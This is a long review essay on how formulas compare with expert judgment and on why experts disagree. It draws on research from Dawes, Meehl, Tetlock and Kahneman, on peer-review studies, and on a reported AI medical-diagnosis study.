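Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can do well even if nobody works out its weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several kinds of formula in five studies. One kind gave every cue the same weight. Another used random weights, with only the direction of each cue set in advance, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favor. The table shows correlations with the actual outcomes.

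| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
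| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Formulas that gave every cue equal weight predicted better than the judges, and better than the models built to copy them, in every comparison. They also beat formulas with fitted weights in three of the four studies that compared the two, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes says fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per cue to do better than equal ones.

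The random weights did about as well as the copies, which also changes the meaning of Goldberg's result. A copy's success may show only that the judge knew which direction each cue pointed, not that the judge judged well how much each one mattered.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues rank people in much the same order. If two cues are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. If the cues correlate at 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the two formulas correlate at 0.93. The cues must first be on a common scale, or a test score in the hundreds would dominate a grade average between 3 and 4.

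Not all of these comparisons are fair to the judges. The fourth study could compare an admissions committee's ratings with later performance only for students the committee had admitted. Those students had a narrow range of committee ratings, which lowers the correlation (range restriction), probably more for the committee than for the formula. The comparison also included only 23 students.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing and recording the right information but bad at combining it. In a study by Einhorn, doctors recorded specific features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the recorded features did predict survival.

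Dawes knew of only one published study in which experts predicted better than formulas copying them. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to say which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the formulas. Goldberg found that some of the financial ratios used in the study had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they copied. A formula's success can therefore depend on technical choices that an expert never has to make. Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly. But he picked that ratio after the outcomes were known, which makes it look better than a ratio chosen in advance.

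### How much do experts lose to their own formulas?

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model results from 259 task settings, most of them laboratory experiments. Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and formulas that copied the judges' own weighting would have averaged 0.64. The match between judges' weights and the best weights averaged 0.81, judges' consistency averaged 0.80 and the predictability of the outcomes averaged 0.79, so no single weakness explains why judges weren't more accurate.

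The gain looks smaller for professionals. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers 52 tasks, most of them close to real decisions, and excludes studies in which judges received feedback. Replacing judges with linear models of their own judgments raised accuracy by 0.07 on average, with gains of 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices. The margins of error for the two groups overlap, so the difference is uncertain. In medicine the gain was about zero. Correcting for measurement error raises the estimated overall gain to 0.23, but anyone using such a formula in practice would have to use imperfect measurements.

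An organization that replaces its experts with formulas that imitate their judgments should therefore expect modest gains in accuracy. If it has records of past outcomes, as Goldberg's study did, it can gain more by fitting a formula to those outcomes.

### The professor with the broken leg

A formula uses only the information its designers put into it. Meehl's example is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A formula based on his past Fridays predicts that he will go this Friday too, because that record is unlikely to include a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he won't.

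Meehl accepted that experts can notice such exceptions, but argued that we should count how often they are right when they overrule the formula. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the formula turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so it helps only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of those cases. If a formula is right 80% of the time, an expert has to overrule it in cases where it is wrong more than two and a half times as often as usual. A broken leg easily meets that test, but a vague feeling that a patient is different may not.

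People also remember a formula's absurd mistakes more easily than an expert's ordinary ones. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better overall.

### Did the scoring decide the contest?

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition, because Meehl scored predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 parolees have identical files and 30 of them will commit another crime. Someone who predicts that none of them will is right in 70 cases. Someone who tries to pick out the 30 from the files alone will, on average, correctly pick 9 and correctly clear 49, for a total of 58. Treating people with identical data differently can only lower the expected score. The best possible prediction depends only on how often people with that data reoffend, and a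 statistical formula estimates that rate.

This proves that no judge who has only the files can expect to beat the best possible rule, but a particular formula could still lose to an expert, since nobody knows the true rates in advance and the expert might estimate them better. The definition doesn't guarantee that a sum of 21 yes-or-no points would match two psychiatrists, or that equal weights would beat an admissions committee. Recht himself points out that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that hospitals may use the same risk score for decades, though these scores can go out of date within years.

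He also objects that an average leaves out what matters to the person concerned. A judge or a doctor may consider benefits that the formula's designers didn't count. This is a good reason not to base a parole decision only on a prediction of reoffending, since parole has other purposes. It is a weaker reason to prefer an expert's prediction to a formula's, because a prisoner also benefits from a method that is usually right. Experts also can't avoid relying on statistics by treating each case as unique. When doctors argued that every patient was unique, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, whom Recht quotes, replied that their own experience with earlier patients would then be no guide either.

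### Why doctors do better in newer reviews

Two recent reviews of medical predictions seem to contradict Grove's. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) examined 46 comparisons between doctors and diagnostic rules for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. The rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases in 36 comparisons. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two. It never both missed fewer cases and spared more patients further tests.

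Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies of predictions about how patients would fare. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.73 for statistical models and 0.71 for clinicians.

| Review | Comparisons | Favored the formula | No clear difference | Favored the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | 6% |
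| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues | 124 | 25% | 47% | 28% |

About half of Grove's comparisons were also ties, so the real conflict is over how often clinicians win.

Part of it comes from how Sanders and colleagues kept score. They counted missed cases and false alarms separately, so a rule that differs from the doctors only in its threshold will look better on one count and worse on the other. One study in their review covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lungs:

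| | Patients cleared | Clots detected | Cleared patients who had a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 67% | 71% | 3.0% |
| Rule | 24% | 96% | 1.3% |

The rule detected far more clots, but it would have sent most of the patients without clots for tests. If suspicion follows a bell curve, as in the earlier example of mammogram readers, the doctors separated patients with and without clots by 1.05 standard deviations and the rule by 1.08, so their skill was almost the same and only their thresholds differed. Sanders and colleagues also think different thresholds explain most of the differences they found.

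The newer reviews also counted a comparison as a tie if the difference was not statistically significant, whereas Grove and colleagues used the size of the difference. Testing for significance produces more ties, but it can't explain why clinicians won 28% of the comparisons in the 2024 review and 6% in Grove's.

A likelier reason is that many of the newer studies did not test what Meehl tested. Doctors who see real patients can use anything they notice, while the rule uses a few listed items. In most of the comparisons Sanders and colleagues found, the doctors also recorded information in a structured way before giving their opinion, which may have improved their judgment. But extra information can't be the whole explanation, because in older research formulas predicted better even when clinicians could collect whatever information they preferred.

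Sanders and colleagues also accepted only rules that researchers had tested on patients other than those used to develop them, for example at another hospital or in a later year. Formulas usually do worse on new cases. In the Illinois study that Dawes summarizes, predictions using the best weights correlated with grades at 0.69 in the sample used to find those weights, but predictions using fitted weights reached only 0.57 on new students from the same university. Accuracy could fall further at a new hospital. Doctors may also be better at these tasks than psychologists are at reading questionnaires, which would fit Kaufmann and Wittmann's finding that copying medical judges brought no gain.

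The 2024 review is too weak to show which of these reasons matters most. Of its 41 studies, 39 had a high risk of bias, and its 124 comparisons came from only 29 studies, so a few studies with many comparisons could have shaped the result. In the 2015 review's studies, when researchers applied the rule afterwards to recorded data, it was usually unclear whether they knew the patients' true diagnoses. Knowing them would favor the rule, so it can't explain why the rules did so poorly.

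Models did have one advantage in the 2024 review, which was that their risk estimates were closer to what happened in the four studies that compared calibration. If a well-calibrated model estimates a 20% risk of death for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them will die. A doctor could rank patients by risk just as well as the model but overestimate every patient's risk by a factor of two.

### An AI that chooses its own questions

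In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that removed both of Meehl's main restrictions. Its AI system, MAI-DxO, asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases, then named a disease without choosing from a short list. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

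*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that an earlier version of the study handicapped its 21 physicians, who diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly, by having them work without textbooks or colleagues. The new study answers part of this objection by allowing textbooks and internet searches. Park Jeong-min (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, gives the physicians' accuracy without reference materials as 22%, so these resources added 14 points and left the physicians 47 points behind the AI. Park also cites TechCrunch's point that hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The study therefore shows that the AI is much better than a generalist working alone, but not that it is better than the doctors who would usually decide these cases.

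In Meehl's contest, the expert and the formula received the same data, and a person had already decided what to collect. Dawes thought that knowing what to look for was the expert's special skill and that a formula couldn't replace it. MAI-DxO also had to decide what to look for. Because the AI and the physicians gathered different information, their scores don't show how much of the AI's lead came from asking better questions and how much from drawing better conclusions. Researchers could find out by giving each the evidence the other had collected.

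The simulated cases were based on what doctors had already seen and written down, so people still did some of the diagnostic work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

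## Do experience and feedback make experts better judges?

Patients, courts and funding agencies generally trust an experienced expert more than a new one. Experience could make experts more accurate, more consistent with their own earlier judgments, or more likely to agree with each other, and any of these can improve without the others. For example, an examiner who develops a settled dislike of long sentences will mark more consistently from year to year, but less accurately, and will agree less with colleagues who don't mind them.

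### Years of practice and accuracy

In mental health, experience seems to add little accuracy. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians with different amounts of training or clinical practice. The more experienced clinicians were more accurate by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a more experienced clinician would do better than a less experienced one about 53% of the time.

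Many such studies compare groups whose experience doesn't differ much. One study compared people who had no clinical experience with people who had a great deal, and found a difference of 1.71 standard deviations, among the largest in the set. Most of the gain may therefore come early.

In medicine, longer practice often goes with worse performance. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32, older or longer-practicing doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Only two found that performance kept improving with experience on any measure. In another two, performance rose and then fell, and one of these found that doctors who had practiced for 6 to 15 years gave the most appropriate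 care.

But 55 of the 62 evaluations measured what doctors knew or whether they followed current standards, not how well they judged difficult cases. A doctor who trained before a treatment existed may simply not have learned about it since. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* found that older physicians were worse at critically appraising research, which may be one reason. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that experienced doctors may be better at diagnosis or at handling complex cases, and that researchers had not rigorously tested this.

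The evidence on patients' survival is thinner. In the strongest study, of 39,007 people hospitalized with heart attacks, mortality was 0.5% higher for each year since the doctor had graduated, but the margin of error just includes zero. Most of the evidence compares older and younger doctors at one point in time, so it doesn't show that individual doctors got worse. Today's younger doctors trained when evidence-based medicine was already standard, so they may not fall behind in the same way.

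### Consistency and agreement

Robert Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same realistic cases twice, either in one session or a few days to several months apart. Average consistency differed between the two designs and between the four areas mainly studied: medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, human resources, and business. The studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Differences between fields also can't show that practice makes people consistent, because some fields have easier cases.

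Experienced people can be inconsistent. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate how many hours various programming tasks would take. Each consultant made 60 estimates over three sessions about a month apart, and six of the tasks appeared twice. On average, the higher estimate for a repeated task was 71% above the lower one. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30 hours for the same task.

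The most consistent consultants were not clearly the most accurate. One consultant's repeated estimates typically differed by only 11%, but in an earlier experiment this person's estimates had typically missed the actual time by 81%. There were only seven consultants, and the more consistent ones were somewhat less accurate if this person is included but somewhat more accurate if not.

Experience also doesn't reliably make experts agree more, as the Second Circuit study of federal judges showed. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study in German hospitals, 79 raters assessed the clinical, economic and organizational value of pharmacists' interventions. The 31 raters with at least ten years' experience agreed with each other less than the full group did on all three. The subgroup is small, but the result is what one would expect if people settle into different habits over the years.

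### Confidence

More information can make experts more confident without making them much more accurate, so their confidence can be a poor guide to whom to believe. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had 32 psychologists and students read a young man's life story in four installments. After each, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how sure they were. Between the first and last installments, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, where guessing would give 20%.

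More confident clinicians tend to be slightly more accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. Assuming both follow a bell curve, the more confident of two clinicians would be the more accurate one about 55% of the time. The true correlation may be slightly higher, because journals seem to have favored small studies that found a weak or negative link.

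Weather forecasters judge how certain they should be much better than most people do. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time, but when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Good calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often events happen, doesn't prove skill by itself. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be wet. A forecaster who can identify the days when rain is 90% likely is both calibrated and informative.

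### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein had opposite views of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within moments. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could tell who would do well, although reports from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. The feeling of certainty survived the reports. When the two wrote a joint article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

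- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with what the expert is trying to judge.
- The expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

Both conditions follow from their view that skilled intuition is recognition. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about particular babies, the nurses identified a set of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The infections produced signs that could be recognized, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn them.

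A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players lose many hands they play well, but good bets pay off over time, so players can learn to recognize them. Stock prices are different, because if public information reliably predicted a rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. In the lens model, this limit on accuracy is called predictability.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

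Practice can stop helping even in a regular environment. Larrick and Feiler point out that people stop improving if they keep repeating cases they can already handle, which could explain why decades of routine work add so little skill.

### Professions that do well and badly

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions show real expertise. Kahneman and Klein report his lists:

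| Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Stockbrokers, intelligence analysts |
| Chess masters, test pilots, photo interpreters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | Court judges |

Shanteau found that the successful professions tended to have predictable outcomes, repeated practice and good feedback. Their experts also tended to judge things that stay the same while being examined, such as soil samples. Experts in many of the unsuccessful professions predict human behavior, which depends on many hidden causes.

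The lists fit the two conditions, but they aren't an independent test of them, because Shanteau sorted the professions before he looked for an explanation. The word "poorly" also can't mean the same thing for every profession, since a stockbroker's picks can lose money but no later event shows that a judge's sentence was wrong.

Professions are also too broad to judge as a whole. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they are good at some tasks and bad at others. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Larrick and Feiler write that financial analysts can estimate what a company's shares should be worth today but can rarely predict how the price will change.

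### Political experts

Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years testing experts' long-range political and economic forecasts and published the results in 2005. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, while Larrick and Feiler describe them as marginally better than novices. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history depends on too many accidents, such as whether the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male or female.

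But long-range forecasters also get poor feedback. Someone who makes a ten-year forecast has to wait ten years to learn whether it was right, and vague wording may let them claim that it was. Tetlock's later work helps separate the two explanations. From 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues ran a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for precisely worded events, most of them less than a year away, and received a score once the outcome was known.

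The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe.

Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved scores by 6% to 11%. The untrained comparison group also received scores, so the improvement measures the benefit of training, not feedback. The best forecasters in one year tended to stay ahead in the next, partly because the organizers had put them together in elite teams. If short-range political events were pure chance, neither training nor past success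 would have made a difference, so at least part of the earlier failure came from asking about the distant future.

### What do experts learn about their mistakes?

Grant reviewers get very little feedback on whether their judgments were right. If the funder rejects a proposal, the applicant may never do the work, so the reviewer can't find out whether it would have succeeded. Larrick and Feiler describe the same problem in hiring, where managers see how the people they hired perform but not how the rejected candidates would have done. A manager who prefers Ivy League graduates may see them succeed without learning that other candidates would have done just as well. Funded projects take years to produce results, and their success depends on much besides the quality of the proposal. Conference reviewers often see the other reviewers' scores within weeks, but these scores show only whether the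 reviewers agreed.

Exam boards in England give examiners much better feedback by using seeds (pre-marked answers). This teaches examiners to match the senior examiners, so if the senior examiners undervalue an unusual but excellent answer, the others will learn to make the same mistake. A teacher who grades only their own class doesn't get even this check.

Pathologists work in a fairly regular environment, at least for clearly harmless and clearly malignant tissue, but they are much more likely to learn that they missed a cancer than that they diagnosed one wrongly. If a pathologist calls a melanoma harmless, the cancer may return, though perhaps years later and at another hospital. If a pathologist calls a harmless mole a melanoma, a surgeon removes more skin and the patient stays well. Because this looks just like a correct diagnosis and a successful cure, acting on the judgment hides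 the mistake, as it did for the typhoid doctor.

A sentencing judge may learn from an appeal that a sentence was unlawful, or see a defendant again after a new crime. The judge is much less likely to hear about people who received a lenient sentence and never offended again, and nobody can observe whether a prisoner would have stayed out of trouble after a shorter sentence. *Expertise*, a set of course notes, makes a similar point about parole judges, who get no rapid feedback on their decisions. Judges also seldom find out what a colleague would have done with the same file, so they can spend years on the bench without learning that they are unusually harsh.

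But experts don't have to learn everything from their own cases. Larrick and Feiler stress that medical students start from what researchers have learned from thousands of earlier patients. Pathologists can therefore learn from studies that followed patients for years, even without hearing what happened to their own patients. This works only if someone has collected the outcomes, and a profession can be wrong for a long time, as when doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries.

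### Why specialists might disagree more

Funders try to find reviewers whose own work is as close as possible to the proposed research. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* tested whether this makes reviewers agree more, using 725 biomedical applications with two reviewers each. They scored each application from 1 (best) to 5 and rated their own expertise in its subject.

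| | More expert pairs | Less expert pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on whether to fund, top 15% of applications | 33% | 35% |
| Agreed on whether to fund, other applications | 82% | 81% |
| Average gap between scores, top 15% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Average gap between scores, other applications | 1.09 | 0.95 |

Reviewers with closer expertise did not agree more, and on the weaker applications they disagreed slightly more. But 90% of the reviewers said they worked in at least the general area of the proposal, so the study compared specialists with near-specialists rather than with generalists. Boudreau and colleagues found no link between expertise and the spread of scores in an experiment where reviewers didn't know who the applicants were. There is therefore stronger evidence that expertise fails to increase agreement than that it reduces it.

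Both studies found that closer experts gave harsher scores, probably because they notice more weaknesses. Noticing more could also make them disagree with each other. Suppose a proposal has ten flaws, two obvious and eight that only a specialist can see. Two generalists each find the obvious two and agree completely. Two specialists each find the obvious two and four of the others. If they find those four independently, each will on average find two flaws that the other misses. If those flaws differ in seriousness, the specialists' scores will differ too. Yet each specialist has found three times as many flaws as either generalist, and together they have found eight of the ten.

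Generalists may also agree with each other because they rely on the same surface signs, such as clear writing or a famous university. Specialists are more likely to have taken sides in their field's disputes over methods and which problems matter.

Less agreement can therefore go with better judgment. In a study of NIH panels, Li counted applicants as connected to panel members who had cited their earlier work. Connected applicants were more likely to get funding, which could have been favoritism. But Li found that using these members' knowledge raised the correlation between the panels' decisions and the quality of the applications by 30%.

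## When experts disagree, is someone wrong?

When two fingerprint examiners reach opposite conclusions about the same prints, at least one of them is wrong. But if one judge sentences a robber to five years and another would give the same robber nine, both may be applying the law correctly. Kappa and the intraclass correlation, which measure how closely experts agree, don't distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement, so they can't show whether anyone has made a mistake.

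### Four reasons to disagree

Suppose two reviewers read the same grant proposal and only one recommends funding it. The other may have made a slip, such as overlooking a planned control group. They may agree on how good the proposal is but have different thresholds, with one willing to fund the best fifth of proposals and the other only the best tenth. They may hold different values, with one caring most about originality and the other about whether the plan will work. Or there may be no single right answer, and even careful reviewers who share the funder's aims could reasonably decide either way.

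When two reviewers disagree because they value different things, one of them may still be wrong. A reviewer who ignores originality is wrong if the funder's rules give it half the marks, but if the rules list originality and feasibility without weighting them, both reviewers may be following the rules.

| Source of disagreement | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Slip | The expert gives a different answer on a second reading, or changes it when a colleague points out what they missed |
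| Threshold | The experts rank the cases in the same order, but one approves more of them |
| Values | The experts split in the same way whenever a certain kind of case comes up, and still do after agreeing on the facts |
| No single right answer | Experts who agree on the facts and the aims still split, and no rule or later event settles the matter |

Most studies collect only one judgment per expert per case, which isn't enough for these tests. The 2021 NeurIPS organizers also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews. Only 7% of the responses sided with the other committee, which means few chairs thought their own committee had made a mistake.

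Experts often can't describe how they judge, so asking them why they disagree doesn't settle the matter. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study in which faculty members set salaries for colleagues from written profiles. Forty of them also stated how much weight they gave each factor. For all 40, weights calculated from some of their decisions predicted their other decisions better than the stated weights did. In another study, managers and union negotiators who had been through a bitter strike were wrongly confident that they understood each other's priorities.

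Researchers can instead infer the weights from many decisions and apply a version of the lens model:

agreement between two judges ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

Here G is how well the two judges' weights match, and R₁ and R₂ are how consistently each judge applies them. If two judges have identical weights but a consistency of 0.7 each, their judgments will correlate at 0.49. The correlation is also 0.49 if their consistency is 0.9 each but their weights match at 0.6. The first pair would agree more if they were more careful, while the second pair disagree mainly about how to weight the evidence.

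Inconsistency can be large enough to hide such differences. Doherty and colleagues report that 16 insurance managers who judged job applicants had consistencies between 0.45 and 0.70. Even if all of them had wanted exactly the same kind of employee, the formula predicts that no two managers' judgments would have correlated above 0.49.

### Do reviewers or applications cause the disagreement?

Two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' stable tendencies explained very little of the disagreement about Norwegian grant applications. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) studied ratings on H1 Connect, a website where invited specialists recommend published biomedical papers. They concluded that the ratings depended more on the judge than on the paper.

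| | Hesselberg and colleagues | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores collected | 134,991 (89,284 in the main analysis) | 239,521 |
| Scale | 1 to 7 | Good, very good, exceptional |
| What the percentages divide up | Each score's distance from the application's average | The scores themselves |
| Reviewers | 3.1% | 61% (11.5% harshness, 49.5% weighting of the paper's features) |
| Applications, or papers and journals | 24.1% | 7% |
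| Funders and their programs | 17.5% | – |
| Unexplained | 55.2% | 32% |

The percentages are shares of different quantities. Hesselberg and colleagues asked why some scores were further than others from the average for the same application. If Reviewer A always scores two points below Reviewer B, both are exactly one point from their average on every application. Their distances don't vary, so the analysis has no variation to explain, even though harshness causes all of their disagreement. The 3.1% means that few reviewers were consistently further from their colleagues than others were, and it doesn't measure how harsh they were.

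In another of their calculations, adjusting for each reviewer's usual scoring level reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. This suggests that differences in harshness explain little of the disagreement at these funders. However, reviewers gave only about 22 scores each on average, and a reviewer who happened to receive weak applications would look harsh.

The 24.1% for applications is also hard to interpret. When two reviewers score an application, they are always equally far from their average. With three reviewers whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve, their distances from the average still correlate at about 0.22, even if no application is harder to agree on than any other. Much of the 24.1% could therefore come from this arithmetic rather than from some applications being ambiguous.

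The largest difference between the studies is in what they leave unexplained. Suppose Judge A values originality and Judge B values rigor, and they rate two papers from 1 to 3:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Original but careless paper | 3 | 1 |
| Careful but routine paper | 1 | 3 |

Both judges average 2, and so do both papers. An analysis based only on which judge gave which paper what rating will find no difference between the judges or between the papers, and will leave all the variation unexplained. If the data also show which paper is original, the analysis can attribute all the variation to the judges' values. Ward and colleagues had this kind of information, because judges on H1 Connect can tag papers with labels such as "new finding" or "technical advance". Hesselberg's team did not, so their 55.2% includes most disagreements of this kind.

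The two studies found similar results for the one quantity both measured, the share of variance in individual scores that came from differences between the items being judged. That share was 18% to 29% for applications at the four Norwegian funders and 18% for papers in Ward's simplest analysis, where judges' overall harshness accounted for 26%.

### How secure is the 61%?

Ward's more detailed result is less certain than the simple one. The 239,521 ratings cover 193,128 papers, so at least three quarters of the papers had only one rating, and from one high rating we can't tell whether the paper was good or the judge was generous. When Ward and colleagues kept only the roughly 76,000 ratings from judges and papers with at least two each, the share attributed to weighting barely changed, but the share attributed to harshness fell.

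Judges also chose which papers to rate. A specialist who writes only about outstanding papers will look lenient, even if any colleague would have rated the same papers just as highly. And because the lowest possible rating is "good", the papers differ less in quality than research in general, which reduces the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between papers.

Another problem with the tags is that each judge tagged the same papers they rated. Some judges may use "new finding" mainly for papers they admire, so the tag would reflect their verdict rather than a feature another judge would also see. When Ward's team randomly shuffled the tags among the ratings, the share attributed to weighting fell from 49% to 0.6%. This shows that tags and ratings are related in ways that differ between judges, but that would also happen if judges chose tags to fit their ratings.

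Two of the published figures are inconsistent. The shares for judges, papers and journals add up to 68%, but Ward and colleagues report that their full model accounts for 42% of the variance. If the 42% is correct and the other components keep their proportions, weighting explains only about 7%. Judges would then account for a little over a quarter of the variance and papers and journals for about an eighth, much as in the simpler analysis. The data therefore support the claim that judges on this website matter more than papers, but not that they matter nearly nine times as much.

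### Is "noise" the right word?

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count variation as noise only if the judgments ought to be the same, but critics reply that whether they ought to be is often in dispute. Doherty and colleagues point out that their own field uses the term "judgment policy" for what the book calls "stable pattern noise", and that a person's policy reflects their goals, values, training and experience. They think differences between policies deserve examination because they often reflect "honest differences of opinion".

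Kahneman and Sibony answer that by noise they mean only unwanted variation. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony accepts that variation is sometimes desirable, but not in professional judgments. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, he says, at least one must be wrong. Kahneman adds that judges should be interchangeable. In a Thought Economics interview, a co-author of the book excludes matters of taste, such as whether Taylor Swift is better than another artist.

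Disagreement between experts is better evidence of a mistake in diagnosis than in sentencing. A sentence may serve to punish, deter, reform or protect the public, and the law often doesn't say which aim comes first, so two judges can rank these aims differently and both follow the law. A noise audit can measure how much they disagree, but it can't establish that the disagreement is unwanted, because that depends on how courts should work.

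Scientists' standards also differ. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that low agreement among peer reviewers may come from reasonable differences in how they interpret and apply a field's criteria, and that nobody has established how much of the disagreement this explains. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) similarly concludes that experts who assess business proposals apply different but reasonable standards, so a single stable standard may not exist. Ofqual relies on the same idea when it defends several "legitimate" marks for one essay.

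How well this defense works depends on what the reviewers disagree about. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sorted ten common criteria by whether reviewers can establish the truth at the time they decide. They judged that reviewers can do so fairly reliably only for complete reporting. In their view, reviewers have limited evidence for five criteria, including technical correctness and reproducibility, and no reliable standard for the other four (novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the journal or conference).

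But a question can have a right answer that nobody knows yet. A proof is valid or invalid even if no reviewer has time to check it, and a forecast that a discovery will matter may turn out to be wrong. It is more reasonable for reviewers to apply different standards when they judge whether a paper suits a particular journal. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* points out that the scientific record would be fairly safe from error if reviewers disagreed mainly about originality and significance rather than rigor. In the NeurIPS experiment, however, one committee found an incorrect proof that the other had missed, which shows that reviewers sometimes disagree about rigor too.

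If a lack of shared standards caused most disagreement, experts in some fields should also disagree much more than experts in others. Hesselberg and colleagues found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the gap was only 13% of the average level. This is weak evidence that differences between schools of thought aren't the main cause, because nearly all of the comparison comes from one funder.

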